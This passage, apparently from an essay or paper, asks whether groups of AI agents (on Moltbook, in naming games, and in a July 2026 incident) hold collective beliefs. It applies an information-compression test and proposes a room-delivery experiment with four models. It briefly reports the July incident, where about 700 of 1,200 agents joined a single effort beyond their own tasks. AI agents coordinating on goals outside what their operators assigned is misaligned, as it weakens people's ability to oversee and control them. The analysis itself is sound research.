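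Other researchers disagree about how much the agents influence each other. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, followed 148,000 agents for a month and concluded that they respond strongly to social rewards, adopt the norms of their communities and enforce them. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) finds many of the same statistical regularities on Moltbook as in human online communities. The studies measure different things, so both sides could be partly right. If Feng and colleagues are right, the rival description has to include agents copying and correcting each other, but it still describes the members and doesn't need to attribute a belief to Moltbook itself.

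Changes over time are just as easy to misread. In Exame's samples, the share of posts that mentioned the lobster religion fell from 16.7% in the early weeks to 0.7% between June and September. This could have happened without the community losing its faith. Over the same period, the ten most active accounts went from writing 6% of the posts to 52%. If those ten never mentioned the religion and everyone else mentioned it in the same share of their posts as before, the overall share would drop by about half without any agent changing its mind. Departing agents or edited instructions could account for the rest.

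Kopteva (2026), in *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents*, shows that such measurements need careful controls. She sampled up to 750 posts at a time over two months, sorted them by age and compared their average meanings. The averages lost much of their similarity within several hours, with no strong weekly cycle. Several other apparent patterns disappeared when she shuffled the data or applied similar controls. The remaining results describe how topics drift, without attributing beliefs to anything.

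We have plenty of data for a count. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) lists several public collections, the largest with 760,000 posts and about 3 million comments from the site's first two weeks. The collections don't include the owners' instructions to their agents, so we would have to estimate each agent's habits from its earlier posts. A bigger problem is that Moltbook as a whole does very little. Its agents have no common task, so there is almost nothing we could predict by attributing a belief to the whole network.

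### Did the swarm want anything?

*The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) suggests that a common task makes the difference, and contrasts Moltbook with an incident in July 2026. In that incident, about 1,200 agents shared a message board and about 700 of them joined a single effort, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

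Recording which 700 of the 1,200 agents joined this effort takes 1,200 × H(0.583), or about 1,176 bits. Saying that the swarm wanted the effort to succeed doesn't shorten that record, and neither does saying that many agents wanted it to. To shorten it, we would need to know which agents had read the board, what they were trying to do and what they had already told each other. These are facts about individual agents, just as who could read Dennett's "Free Lunch" sign is a fact about individual people.

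*The Crowd in the Machine* compares the agents' behaviour with that of people in an emergency, who form groups and sometimes sacrifice themselves for others. It also stresses that the agents achieved things together that none could have achieved alone. This rules out the explanation that each agent cared only about its own task. But we would also expect the sacrifices if many individual agents wanted their group to succeed.

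Saying "the swarm wanted it" would add to our explanation if the effort continued in ways we couldn't predict from its members. Suppose someone replaced half the agents with new ones, and the effort went on. That would be hard to predict from the agents alone if the new ones knew nothing about the effort. If they could read the board, "agents that read the board tend to join in" would explain it, much as a navy's rules explain what its new officers do. Outsiders can't yet test this on the July incident, because OpenAI, which ran the agents, limited how much of their recorded reasoning METR could publish.

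The best case for a group of agents having a belief of its own would involve a shared memory. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so a group could build up a set of notes that no member reads in full. One agent might write that a door is locked, another that the key is in the cellar, and a third that the cellar has flooded. If the group then stopped planning to use the door, although no agent had put the three notes together, the shortest description of the group's behavior might be that it believed it could not use the door.

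We would have to check that no agent had worked this out and told the rest. Existing groups also seem bad at combining what their members know. Kopteva cites research in which teams of agents watered down their experts' knowledge to reach a consensus, and did worse than their best member.

So far, no collective of AI agents has passed the compression test. For copies that never interact, the rival explanation that they share a model is enough. In the naming game, a rule about individual agents does far better than a group preference while the agents are reaching agreement. On Moltbook, a group belief would explain little, and nobody has published the comparison the test requires for Riedl's groups or the July incident. The individual agents may still have beliefs, since ascribing goals and beliefs to each of them could save many bits even when ascribing them to the group saves none.

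This conclusion could change as the agents improve. The game experiments used models from 2023 to 2025, and the weakest model Riedl tried, Llama-3.1-8B, mostly failed to coordinate.

### An experiment that could settle it

A small experiment could fairly test whether attributing a belief to a group of agents helps predict what the group does. Twenty copies of one model have to meet a delivery that arrives in one of eight rooms. In each round, every agent receives one clue, may send a short message to another agent, may read and write one page of a shared notebook, and then goes to a room. We want to predict which room most of them choose.

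The clues should be of different kinds, such as timetables, sightings, and warnings that another clue is out of date. Otherwise a simple rule like "the group goes to the room with the most clues" would probably predict everything the group does.

With 40 rounds in each of 200 runs, individual agents would make 160,000 decisions. This is feasible, since Riedl's preliminary tests alone involved 7,150 games with 3 to 15 agents each. The computer would log every prompt, clue, message, note and move. We would fit four models to the first 100 runs and use them to predict the other 100.

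| Model | What it uses to predict the group's choice |
|---|---|
| Independent | Separate habits for each agent, applied to its own clues and past moves |
| Shared-model | One set of habits for all the copies, applied to each agent's prompt, clues and past moves |
| Pairwise-coupled | The shared habits, plus one rule for how an agent responds to the messages and notes it reads |
| Group-agent | One goal and one set of beliefs for the whole group, based on all the clues, with an allowance for mistakes |

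The first three models give a probability for each agent's move, from which we can calculate the most likely majority. They may also ascribe goals and beliefs to the agents, including beliefs about each other. The pairwise-coupled model should use a single rule for all pairs. Using a separate number for each agent's influence on each other agent would take 380 numbers at 10 bits each, adding 3,800 bits to the model's description. The group-agent model could then score better merely because we had described the pairwise-coupled model badly.

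As in our procedure for collectives, we score each model by its log loss, which is the number of bits it needs to record the choices in the held-out runs, plus the number of bits needed to state the model. Each prediction can use everything logged before the choice. We should also try simple rules for the whole group, and the group-agent model must need fewer total bits than every other model, including these rules.

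Only 25 of the held-out runs should repeat the original conditions. In another 25, we use false clues that point to the wrong room only when combined, to test whether the group can be mistaken in a way that no member is. In the next 25, we replace half the agents midway, and in the last 25, we block all messages so the agents must rely on the notebook. A group with a goal of its own should keep pursuing it by whatever means remain.

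The held-out runs contain 4,000 group choices, which take 12,000 bits to list. Suppose the group-agent model saves 0.15 bits per choice compared with its best rival, or 600 bits in all, but takes 200 more bits to state. Its compression gain is then 400 bits. We could count this as a pass if the gain came mostly from the new conditions, didn't depend on a few unusual runs, and stayed positive when we wrote the models in another programming language. We would also have to choose the group's goal in advance, to rule out trivial goals.

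A model with public parameters would be best, because we could rerun it on each agent's logged input and calculate the exact probability of every move. This would show how far the best rival's predictions fall short of the best possible ones. If the gap is large, someone may still find a better description of the agents, and we should treat the pass as provisional.

If the shared-model description does best, the group is just a set of similar agents. If the pairwise-coupled model does best or ties, the agents influence each other, but we can predict what they do together without attributing a belief to the group.
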